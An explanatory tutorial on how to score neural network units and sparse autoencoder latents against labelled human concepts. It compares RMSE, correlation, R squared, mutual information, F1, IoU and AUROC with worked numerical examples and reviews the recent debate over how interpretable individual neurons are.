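# How to score a neural network's units against human concepts when they do not match one to one

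## What does it mean for a unit to correspond to a concept?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic, computing thousands or millions of intermediate numbers along the way. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One way to check a guess is to compare the numbers with something people already know about the inputs, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether a photograph contains a dog. A number that rises whenever a dog appears, and stays flat otherwise, looks like a dog detector. Scoring that resemblance takes some care because the numbers have no known order or scale, and their count rarely matches the number of labelled properties.

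A *unit* is one number that a network computes for each input, and its value on a particular input is its *activation*. The most familiar unit is the neuron, which *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes as taking inputs from several other units and outputting a single number. A *concept* is a labeled property of the input. The *ground truth* is the set of labels, or the hidden factors from which a researcher generated the data.

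Suppose a network with four units, A to D, reads six sentences, and a linguist has marked whether each of three concepts is present (1) or absent (0) in each sentence.

| Sentence | Past tense | Dog | Question | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog barked. | 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 1.2 | 0 | 2 |
| The dog barks. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| The train left. | 1 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
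| The train leaves. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the dog bark? | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.9 | 4 |
| Does the train leave? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Unit A tracks the past tense perfectly, but with the sign flipped and at three times the scale. Unit B responds to dogs in statements and unit C to dogs in questions, so it takes both to cover the dog label. Unit D adds 2 for the past tense and 2 for a question, so a reading of 2 could come from either.

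Neurons are the units that a network comes with. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) supplies a different set. It is a second network, and it learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Write *a* for the list of *n* activations in one layer. The autoencoder computes *m* new numbers *f*₁, …, *f*ₘ, its *latents*, and rebuilds the list as

*a* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

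where *b* is a constant offset and each *d* is a direction, meaning a fixed list of *n* numbers that the autoencoder has learned. Training rewards a close reconstruction and discourages the use of many latents at once, so on any one input nearly all the latents are zero. The dictionary is usually much larger than *n*, and the researcher chooses its size. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* likens that choice to a "knob" for resolution: a small set of latents gives a coarse view that is easier to understand, and a large set brings out subtler properties. A latent count that differs from the number of concepts is therefore no evidence about the model.

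### Where ground truth comes from

Synthetic data permit the firmest conclusions because the researcher knows exactly which features are present. (A *feature* here is any property that the activations encode, whether or not anyone has labelled it.) The researcher draws the features' values at random, mixes them into activation vectors by a known rule, and trains an autoencoder on the result. If no latent recovers one of the features, the method has missed something that is there. But we cannot tell from a score on synthetic data whether a language model's activations have the same structure.

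Formal grammars are closer to practice. A grammar is a set of rules for generating sentences, and the rules that produced a sentence also supply its labels without error. A network trained on such sentences develops its own internal representation, so a good match is evidence that training alone produced a unit for the grammar's category. A poor match is harder to interpret, because the network may handle the sentences well without using the grammar's categories.

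Human annotation covers the things people most want to find in natural text and images. But annotators make mistakes and label only what they think of, so a unit without a match may respond to something nobody labelled. Whatever the source of the labels, a match shows only that a unit varies with a concept. To show that the network uses the unit, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by switching the unit off and observing the output.

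### The possible relations

Several of the following relations can hold at once in the same network.

- One to one up to order, scale and sign. Each concept has a unit of its own, whose activation is the concept's value times a constant, perhaps a negative one, and perhaps with an offset. Unit A and the past tense are such a pair.
- One to one through a curve. The unit rises or falls steadily with the concept, but out of proportion to it. A unit for the number of dogs in a photograph might read 0, 1, 1.4 and 1.7 for zero to three dogs.
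- Split concept. The information about one concept lies in several units, as "dog" does in B and C.
- Mixed unit. One unit responds to several concepts, as D does.
- Missing concept. No unit, and no combination of units, carries information about the concept.
- Unit with no labelled concept. The unit may track sentence length, say, when the linguist labelled only tense, dogs and questions.

A network can encode a concept without having a separate unit for it. No unit in the table follows "question" alone, but D plus two thirds of A equals twice the question label, because A cancels the past-tense part of D. Scores differ in how much credit they give a network for information that is only available by combining units.

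### What a learner without labels can recover

A hidden quantity is *identifiable* if enough data would determine it. Hidden features are *identifiable up to permutation and rescaling* if enough data would determine everything about them except their order and each one's scale and sign.

An unsupervised learner, which never sees the labels, cannot determine the scale, sign or order of the features from the data alone. Suppose that two features with values *z*₁ and *z*₂ produce the activations *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂. The sum stays the same if we double every value of *z*₁ and halve the direction *d*₁, if we flip the sign of both, or if the two features swap names. All these descriptions fit every data point equally well, so more data cannot distinguish them. Some training set-ups do fix a convention. For example, the latents of a standard SAE cannot be negative, so a feature that takes both signs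 needs two latents, one for each sign.

Even this much recovery depends on assumptions about the features. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are independent and follow the bell curve with equal spread, their values form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. The learner could then return (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2, each a mix of both features. If the features are sparse, meaning that each is zero most of the time, the values instead concentrate along the true directions, and a learner can search for those directions. Where the features combine through something more complicated than a sum, a learner may recover them on a distorted scale. For example, returning *z*₁³ loses no information, because a later step can take the cube root. In that setting, a one-to-one match between units and features counts as full success even if the relationship is curved.

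### Superposition

A layer with *n* neurons can have at most *n* directions at right angles to each other, but it can have many more that are nearly at right angles. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that networks use these extra directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. For example, two neurons can represent three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The first neuron's value is then 1 for feature one and −0.5 for either of the others, so it mixes all three features. The second neuron's value is 0 both when only feature one is active and when no feature is.

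The features can still be recovered as long as they rarely occur together. We read a feature by multiplying each unit's activation by that unit's entry in the feature's direction, adding the products, and setting negative results to zero. With feature one alone, the three readings are 1, 0 and 0. With features one and two together, they are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right features appear at half strength. With all three active, the directions cancel and every reading is 0. Superposition lets a network represent more features, but they interfere when they occur together, which is why the hypothesis is paired with the assumption that features are sparse.

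Mixed neurons do not prove superposition. The blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes *polysemanticity*, the observation that a neuron fires on several unrelated concepts, from superposition, which is one explanation for it. For example, two features represented by two neurons can be orthogonal to each other but diagonal to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

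### How common are mixed neurons?

For several years, the usual view was that nearly all neurons respond to a mix of concepts. In the best-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. In a small one-layer model at Anthropic, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An automated project at OpenAI, which Cammarata had started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons were a poorer basis for explaining the image network AlexNet than principal components, the directions along which activations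 vary most. Sparse autoencoders were a response to the view that most neurons are mixed.

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its evidence. Retraining InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, but the same size and data, raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99–100%. The essay also gives a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Neurons in such models can take positive and negative values, and Cammarata explains each sign, or "pole", separately. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Anyone scoring neurons against labels can likewise score each neuron twice, once for each sign.

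The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata regards that as one job with offshoots. The same neuron is mixed when scored against a list of labels with separate entries for the letter string and for home repairs. An auditor who looks at a neuron before describing it can choose a concept that fits, but a researcher whose labels are fixed in advance cannot. A high share of single-job neurons therefore does not guarantee high scores.

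A description written to fit a neuron's activations can still be tested on new text. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given these descriptions, a judge model could tell passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a lenient comparison, since most random text has nothing to do with the neuron. They also found that most neurons have a single use or a dominant one, though some are "genuinely polysemantic". Their account works best for strong activations. Descriptions become vague for weak ones, which also affect the model less.

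Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view at Anthropic by asking a different question. Each neuron in these models adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the running total that later layers read. Shone and Dunlap examined what that contribution means as well as what activates the neuron, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both in text that calls for the name of John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron has one meaning when judged by its output, but its inputs mix computer security with the Bible, and a comparison of activations with input labels would record that mixture. The 1% figure therefore does not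 estimate how many neurons such a comparison would find mixed.

On either view, a concept can still be split across several units. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons selected by an AI agent or a simple similarity search generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

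Other researchers doubt how far the new results reach. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Cammarata's work interesting but not a significant update, and Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters worries more specifically about the choice of texts, because the findings might not hold for gibberish, jailbreak prompts or patterns that a model has to learn on the spot. Unit D in the table shows how this can happen. It matches the past tense perfectly on the four statements, and only the questions reveal the mixture.

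Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons they tested and found that the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep the rise at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These results concern how many units take part in a prediction and don't show how many concepts each unit serves. The same group plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure directly.

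The answer may also differ between parts of one model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, the running total that neurons add their vectors to, but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition is needed much more in the residual stream, and that having it everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, single coordinates of the residual stream will score badly against almost any list of concepts, even in a model whose neurons score well.

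## Why not measure the error between the unit and the label?

The most direct way to compare a unit with a label is to subtract one from the other. The *root mean squared error* (RMSE) does this for every input and summarises the differences in one number. If *u* is the unit's activation and *y* the label, then

RMSE = √(average of (*u* − *y*)² over all inputs)

An RMSE of 0 means that the unit equals the label on every input. RMSE suits weather forecasts because the prediction and the outcome are both in degrees and each forecast is for a known day. Hidden units don't share a scale with the labels, and we don't know in advance which unit corresponds to which label.

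Suppose only the last two of four photographs contain a dog, so the label is (0, 0, 1, 1). Unit E's activations are (2, 2, 12, 12), which separate the two groups perfectly. Unit F's are (0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5), the same pair of values with and without a dog, so it carries no information about dogs. E differs from the label by 2, 2, 11 and 11. The squares average 62.5, so the RMSE is 7.9. F differs by 0.5, 0.6, −0.4 and −0.5, for an RMSE of 0.5. RMSE therefore ranks F far above E, although F's correlation with the label is 0 and E's is 1.

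Unit E would match the label exactly if we subtracted 2 and divided by 10. RMSE counts this difference in scale as error, even though nothing in the network's training tied the unit to a scale from 0 to 1. RMSE also penalizes a difference in sign. Unit A in the table of six sentences outputs −3 for the past tense and 0 otherwise, and its RMSE against the past-tense label is 2.83, while a unit that always outputs 0 would get 0.71.

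We also need to know which unit to compare with which label. Picking the unit with the lowest error for each label does not work, because it favours units whose readings happen to lie near the range from 0 to 1. In the photograph example, it would pair "dog" with F.

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an electrical circuit. The hidden factors are temperature *T*, resistance *R*, current *I* and voltage *V*, and the learned units are 2*T*, −*R*, 0.5*I* and 3*V*. The units match the factors one to one, up to order, scale and sign, but every unit has a nonzero raw RMSE.

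### Rescaling the unit first

An obvious repair is to multiply the unit by a constant *a*, add a constant *b*, and choose both so that the result comes as close to the label as possible. For any *a*, the best *b* makes the two averages equal, so only the deviations from the averages matter. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the label and *t* that of the unit. The correlation *r* is the average product of the two series' deviations, divided by *s* × *t*. Expanding the square gives

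mean squared error = *s*² − 2*a* × *r* × *s* × *t* + *a*²*t*²

This is smallest when *a* = *r* × *s*/*t*. Substituting that value leaves *s*²(1 − *r*²), and therefore

lowest possible RMSE = *s* × √(1 − *r*²)

For E the best choice is *a* = 0.1 and *b* = −0.2, and the error drops to 0. For F the best choice is *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5, which ignores the unit and leaves an error of 0.5, the label's standard deviation.

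Since *s* depends only on the label, it is the same for every unit we compare with that label. The fitted error therefore ranks units exactly as the absolute value of the correlation does. The table shows the effect on the past-tense label and the four units from the six sentences.

| Unit | Raw RMSE | Correlation | RMSE after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (past tense, sign flipped) | 2.83 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
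| B (dogs in statements) | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| C (dogs in questions) | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| D (past tense plus question) | 1.58 | 0.73 | 0.34 |

C has the lowest raw error and A has the highest. C's error is low because its reading is zero on five of the six sentences, and zero is at most 1 away from a label of 0 or 1.

A unit that never changes on the chosen inputs has *t* = 0, so its correlation is undefined. Its fitted error is still *s*, the same as for a correlation of 0, so it makes sense to set its correlation to 0. The formula gives a negative correlation as much credit as a positive one of the same size, because *a* may be negative. A researcher who wants a sparse autoencoder's latent to be active only when the concept is present can rule out negative values of *a*. Every negatively correlated latent then gets an error of *s*, as if its correlation were 0.

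### Averaging errors over several concepts

The fitted error works for one concept, but averaging it over many concepts creates a new problem. A concept's *base rate*, *p*, is the fraction of inputs that contain it. After fitting, a useless unit can do no better than output *p* every time. It is then wrong by 1 − *p* on a fraction *p* of the inputs and by *p* on the rest, so its RMSE is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). That is 0.5 for a base rate of 50% and about 0.1 for a base rate of 1%.

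A low error on a rare concept therefore doesn't show that a unit has learned it. A unit with no information about the rare concept gets an error of 0.1, while a unit for the common concept needs a correlation of 0.98 with the label to get an error that low. This also distorts comparisons between networks. A network with a perfect unit for the common concept and no information about the rare one has an average error of 0.05 across the two concepts. A network with a perfect unit for the rare concept and no information about the common one has an average error of 0.25. The second network's average error is five times higher, even though each network has learned one of the two concepts.

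Dividing by the label's variance removes this difference. The result is *R squared*:

*R*² = 1 − (mean squared error)/*s*²

A useless unit now gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1 at any base rate, and both networks in the example average 0.5. After the best rescaling and shift, *R*² is the square of the correlation. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE*, recommend *R*² for regression in general on similar grounds. They give the example of two mental-health studies, one with a depression scale from 0 to 100 and the other with a scale from 0 to 10, whose *R*² values are comparable although their RMSEs are not. On a single target, RMSE and *R*² rank models in the same order, as Chicco and colleagues point out, because the target's variance is the same for every model.

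Dividing by the variance does not replace the fitting step, however. With E's raw readings, *R*² is 1 − 62.5/0.25 = −249, while F, the useless unit, still scores higher at −0.02. A paper that reports *R*² for hidden units must have fitted them to the labels first.

Medical statisticians know the base-rate problem from the *Brier score*, the mean squared error between a predicted probability and an outcome of 0 or 1. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2026), Hoessly advises against comparing Brier scores across populations. *Survival prediction models* describes the same correction as above, which divides the score by the score of a model that gives every patient the same probability and subtracts the result from 1.

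But the best possible score can differ between populations with the same base rate. Hoessly considers three populations in which half the patients have the outcome. If every patient's true risk is 0.5, predicting that risk exactly still gives an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best expected score is about 0.17, and if every risk is either 0 or 1, it is 0. The corresponding values of *R*² are 0, one third and 1.

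Mistakes in the labels have a similar effect on concept scores, and the effect is larger for rare concepts. Suppose a unit tracks the true concept perfectly, but an annotator mislabels a random 1% of inputs. At a base rate of 50%, the unit's *R*² is 0.96. At a true base rate of 1%, half of the inputs labelled as containing the concept do not contain it, and the unit's *R*² falls to 0.49. A low score on a rare concept may therefore be due to label errors, so it is worth checking some of the labels by hand before attributing the score to the network.

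### One unit or all of them?

Papers also use *R*² for a regression that predicts the label from all the units together, and this can be much higher than the *R*² for any single unit. In the six sentences, the best single unit for "question" is D, with an *R*² of 0.47. The weighted sum of D and A given earlier predicts the label perfectly, so its *R*² is 1. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) gives a general proof that one set of activations can be perfectly predictable from another while the alignment between individual pairs is arbitrarily small.

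The joint score also depends on the kind of regression. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, trained several networks on computer-generated pictures of a teapot, each determined by five known factors: two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue. The networks compressed each picture into ten numbers, and a regression predicted the factors from those numbers. With linear regression, the normalised RMSE was 0.23 for a network called InfoGAN and 0.37 for a variational autoencoder (VAE), another kind of network that learns compressed codes for images. With random forests, which average many decision trees and can fit curved relationships, the order reversed, with 0.13 for InfoGAN and 0.09 for the VAE.

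One reason is that the horizontal viewing angle runs around a circle. Several of the learned units resembled its sine or cosine, and a weighted sum of those does not recover the angle. A more flexible regression can recover information that a straight-line fit misses, but the regression then computes part of the concept itself. For a single unit, a fit must adjust at least the scale, shift and sign, and the measures in the next section differ partly in which other adjustments they allow.

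### When raw error is the right measure

Some units do have an agreed pairing, scale and sign, because someone trained them to output the labels. In a *concept bottleneck model*, the network first predicts a list of concepts and then computes its final answer from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one by resizing a layer to have one neuron per concept and adding a training penalty for the difference between each neuron's output and its label.

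One of Koh and colleagues' tasks was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, which radiologists had also graded. The bottleneck's neurons had an average RMSE of about 0.53. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network without concept labels and fitted weighted sums of its activations to the same concepts, which gave 0.68. They also reported average correlations of 0.84 for the bottleneck and 0.72 for the weighted sums. The correlations help because a reader who doesn't know how widely the grades vary can't tell whether an RMSE of 0.53 is good.

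The scale matters here because people can overwrite the neurons. A radiologist who sees a wrong grade for a bone spur can replace the neuron's value with the correct grade, and the later layers recompute the diagnosis. A neuron whose value is always twice the grade correlates perfectly with it, but if she entered the grade itself, the later layers would compute the diagnosis as if the spur were half as severe. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten concepts with their true values, the RMSE of the final arthritis grade fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In a version trained with little weight on the concept labels, replacing the concepts made the final grade slightly less accurate.

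Even a bottleneck's neurons are not always on the label's scale. For a second task, identifying birds from 112 yes-or-no attributes, some of the models passed on raw scores without converting them to probabilities. To correct an attribute in those models, the researchers set the neuron to the 5th percentile of its values for "no" and the 95th for "yes", instead of 0 or 1. Measuring the error between such a neuron and the label makes sense only after converting its score to a probability.

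A predictor of probabilities is *calibrated* if, for example, the concept is present in 80% of the inputs to which it gives a probability of 80%. Correlation cannot test calibration, because dividing every probability by ten leaves the correlation unchanged. Squared error can detect that change. However, *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of predicted probabilities, reflects both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. A low score therefore does not show that a predictor is calibrated. In an example from Hoessly, a predictor gives two patients their exact risks of 30% and 70%, and its expected Brier score is 0.21. A miscalibrated predictor that gives 44% and 100% to patients whose risks are 20% and 80% has practically the same expected score. Anyone who needs calibrated probabilities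 should check calibration separately.

A bottleneck neuron can also predict its concept accurately while encoding other information. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn their concepts from another AI model's labels instead of an expert's. They found no strong link between concept accuracy and other aspects of concept quality. They illustrate the problem with a neuron for "young" that also encodes the name of a basketball team in the photograph, which helps the model guess that the person is male.

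### Reconstruction error does not involve concepts

Papers on sparse autoencoders routinely report *reconstruction error*, the difference between the autoencoder's input activations and the activations it rebuilds from its latents. Researchers often convert this error into *explained variance*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. The formula resembles *R*², but neither measure uses concept labels, so neither can show whether any latent matches a concept.

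Very different latents can give the same reconstruction. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves this for a linear autoencoder whose directions are at right angles. Rotating the directions and the latents together leaves every reconstruction unchanged, even if it turns a latent for dogs and a latent for the past tense into two mixtures of both. A sparsity penalty is higher for some rotations than for others, but the reconstruction error is the same for all of them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports three designs that explained about 71% of the variance in synthetic data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

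Explained variance can be misleading even about the reconstruction, because high-variance directions dominate it, much as common concepts dominate an average of raw errors. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports autoencoders that explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations of the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. Nearly all of that variance lay along a single direction, which the autoencoders reproduced almost exactly. They left 33% of the variance in all the other directions unexplained.

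## Which measure should score one unit against one concept?

For most purposes, Pearson correlation is the best single measure. An error measure that allows for scale, shift and sign ranks units by the strength of their correlation with the concept. Papers also use about ten other measures, which mostly agree on common concepts. But on a concept present in 1% of inputs, the same unit can score 0.99 on one measure and 0.5 on another.

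### Measures that use the size of the activation

*Pearson correlation* is the *r* in the formula for the fitted error. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. Adding a constant to the unit's activations or multiplying them by a positive constant doesn't change it, but it falls if the activations vary among the inputs that contain the concept. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs contain a dog, and a unit is active on exactly those 100. Its activation is 1 on 90 of them and 20 on the other ten. Any threshold between 0 and 1 separates the photographs perfectly, but the ten strong activations lower the correlation to 0.45.

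*Spearman correlation* replaces every value with its rank and then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It has the same range as Pearson correlation, and any curve that keeps rising scores 1. For example, if images with zero, one, two and three dogs are equally common, the unit that reads 0, 1, 1.4 and 1.7 for those counts has a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with the number of dogs and a Spearman correlation of 1.

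Spearman correlation works badly for rare yes-or-no concepts. If a unit never gives the same reading twice, the maximum correlation at a base rate of *p* is √(3*p*(1 − *p*)). That is 0.87 at a base rate of 50% but only 0.17 at 1%, because nearly all the variation in the ranks comes from the order of inputs that don't contain the concept. The maximum is much higher for a unit that is exactly zero on most inputs, since tied readings share one rank.

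*Cosine similarity* is the Pearson formula without subtracting the means:

cosine = (sum of *u* × *y*) / √(sum of *u*² × sum of *y*²)

Cosine similarity also runs from −1 to 1, or from 0 to 1 if neither series has negative values. Multiplying a unit's readings by a positive constant doesn't change its cosine, but adding a constant does. Unit F in the four-photograph example carries no information about dogs, but its cosine with the dog label is 0.70, only because its readings are all positive. Unit E, the perfect one, gets 0.99. For a unit that is zero on almost every input, the means are close to zero, so cosine and correlation are nearly equal.

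*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing the unit's reading reduces uncertainty about the label, measured in bits:

mutual information = sum over all pairs of values of *p*(*u*, *y*) × log₂[*p*(*u*, *y*) / (*p*(*u*) × *p*(*y*))]

Mutual information runs from 0 to the label's *entropy*, the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the unit, so dividing by the entropy gives a score from 0 to 1. It picks up relationships of any shape. A unit that is active on very short and very long sentences may have no correlation with length, but its mutual information with length is high. The direction of the relationship doesn't affect the score, so a unit that fires on every photograph without a dog scores as well as a dog detector. With continuous activations, a researcher has to bin them or estimate the probabilities some other way, and with few examples per bin the estimate tends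 to be too high.

### Measures for a unit that is on or off

The remaining measures treat the unit as a detector that either fires or does not. Four counts describe its performance: true positives (TP), where the unit fires and the concept is present; false positives (FP), where it fires but the concept is absent; false negatives (FN), where it does not fire but the concept is present; and true negatives (TN), where it does not fire and the concept is absent. These measures all range from 0 to 1.

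- *Accuracy* = (TP + TN) / (all inputs). On a rare concept, nearly all the credit comes from true negatives.
- *Precision* = TP / (TP + FP), the share of firings that are correct. It ignores misses.
- *Recall* = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the concept's appearances that the unit catches. It ignores false alarms.
- *F1* = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is low if either of them is low.
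- *Intersection over union* (IoU) = TP / (TP + FP + FN), the overlap between the firings and the concept, divided by the area they cover together.

F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so both measures always rank units in the same order. They ignore true negatives, which is helpful for rare concepts but misleading for very common ones. If 90% of sentences contain a noun, a unit that fires on every sentence gets an F1 of 0.95 for "contains a noun", although its correlation with the label is zero.

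Pearson correlation also works on a unit that is on or off. If we code firing and presence as 1 and their absence as 0, the formula reduces to

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Statisticians call this the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). The abbreviation is ambiguous because interpretability papers also use it for the mean correlation coefficient, an average over many matched pairs. Some authors also rescale the Matthews coefficient. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) reports it on a scale from 0 to 1, so a value of 0.5 in its results means no association.

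Two further measures avoid picking a threshold by using all of them. The *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC) is the probability that a random input with the concept gets a higher activation than a random input without it, counting ties as half. The *area under the precision–recall curve* (AUPRC) averages the precision as the threshold falls and recall rises from 0 to 1. Both measures run from 0 to 1 and depend only on the order of the activations. A useless unit gets an AUROC of 0.5 on average and an AUPRC of roughly the concept's base rate.

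AUROC can be high for a rare concept even when a unit's strongest activations are all wrong. Suppose that, in the set of 10,000 photographs, a unit's 100 strongest activations are on photographs without dogs and the next 100 are on the 100 photographs with dogs. The AUROC is 0.99, because the 100 errors are only 1% of the 9,900 photographs without dogs, while the AUPRC is 0.31. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses AUPRC for this reason when it scores dictionary elements against one image class at a time, such as each of the 1,000 object classes in the ImageNet photo collection.

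A good AUROC on a rare concept may also be luck. Hermary and colleagues scored random predictions 100 times at each of many base rates. The average AUROC stayed near 0.5, but some runs exceeded that by as much as 0.25, so a useless detector could score about 0.75.

### An example with a 1% base rate

Suppose unit G fires on all 100 dog photographs and on 100 of the other 9,900, so it is too broad. Unit H is too narrow, since it fires on 50 of the dog photographs and on nothing else. The last column gives the scores of a unit that never fires.

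| Measure | G (too broad) | H (too narrow) | Never fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 1.00 | undefined |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pearson (Matthews) correlation | 0.70 | 0.71 | undefined, set to 0 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.71 | undefined, set to 0 |
| AUROC | 0.995 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
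| Mutual information / label entropy | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0 |

G has the same accuracy as a unit that never fires, and its AUROC is almost perfect even though half its firings are wrong. Both scores would be much lower for a common concept. If dogs were in 25% of the photographs, and G fired on all of them and on as many others, its accuracy would be 0.75 and its AUROC 0.83. Precision, recall, F1 and IoU would not change, and the correlation would be 0.58.

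Precision gives H a perfect score, and would also give one to a unit that fired on one dog and missed the other 99. Precision-only scores are still in use. The "class purity" in *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) is the share of a latent's activating images that belong to the most common class among them, so a latent can score 1 by firing on a single image.

F1 weights precision and recall equally, but a researcher may care more about one. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) recommends F0.5, a variant that gives precision more weight. H scores 0.83 on F0.5 and G scores 0.56. The paper's method then combines several latents for one concept, so a latent that catches only half the dogs is still useful if it raises few false alarms.

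### When does a unit count as firing?

Zero is the natural threshold for the latents of a sparse autoencoder, because they are exactly zero on most inputs. Klotz and colleagues count any value above zero as firing, as does *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data. An activation of 0.01 then counts as much as one of 10. Klotz and colleagues accept this because they think a latent that is weakly active for one concept and strongly active for another does not separate the concepts well enough and should score badly.

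A threshold of zero also penalizes a latent that responds strongly to its concept and weakly to many other things. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that, for most autoencoder designs, F1 declined once the number of latents active per input passed an optimum. A probe (a small classifier trained on a latent's activations) can avoid this penalty by learning a higher threshold.

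A neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero, so researchers often count only a fixed fraction of its strongest activations as firing. That fraction limits the neuron's IoU with a concept. If a unit fires on a fraction *α* of inputs and the concept is present on a fraction *p*, the IoU cannot exceed the smaller fraction divided by the larger. With a threshold at the top 0.5%, even a perfect unit scores at most 0.5 for a concept present on 1% of inputs, and at most 0.05 for one present on 10%.

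*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) is the classic example of using a fixed fraction. It compared each unit in image networks with 1,197 visual concepts, most of them labelled pixel by pixel. A unit counted as active wherever its reading was in its top 0.5% across all image positions. It counted as a detector for a concept if the IoU between its active regions and the concept's labelled regions, computed over the whole data set, exceeded 0.04.

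Two regions of equal size have an IoU of 0.04 when about 8% of each overlaps the other. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 0.04 cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained, and notes that only a small fraction of units pass it even in the network that Bau and colleagues rated most interpretable. The low scores are partly due to the firing threshold, because a unit active on 0.5% of the image area cannot reach 0.04 for any concept that covers more than an eighth of that area.

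Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so the low cut-off matters less for comparisons. In one such comparison, they randomly rotated the 256 units of a layer in the image network AlexNet. This preserved all the information in the layer, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The drop is good evidence that the original units match concepts better than random mixtures of them do, although an IoU of 0.04 for "dog" is still weak evidence that a particular unit detects dogs.

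In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi kept the 0.5% threshold but chose the best unit for each concept on one set of images and computed its IoU on another. This prevents a lucky choice from inflating the score. A researcher who tries several firing thresholds should take the same precaution.

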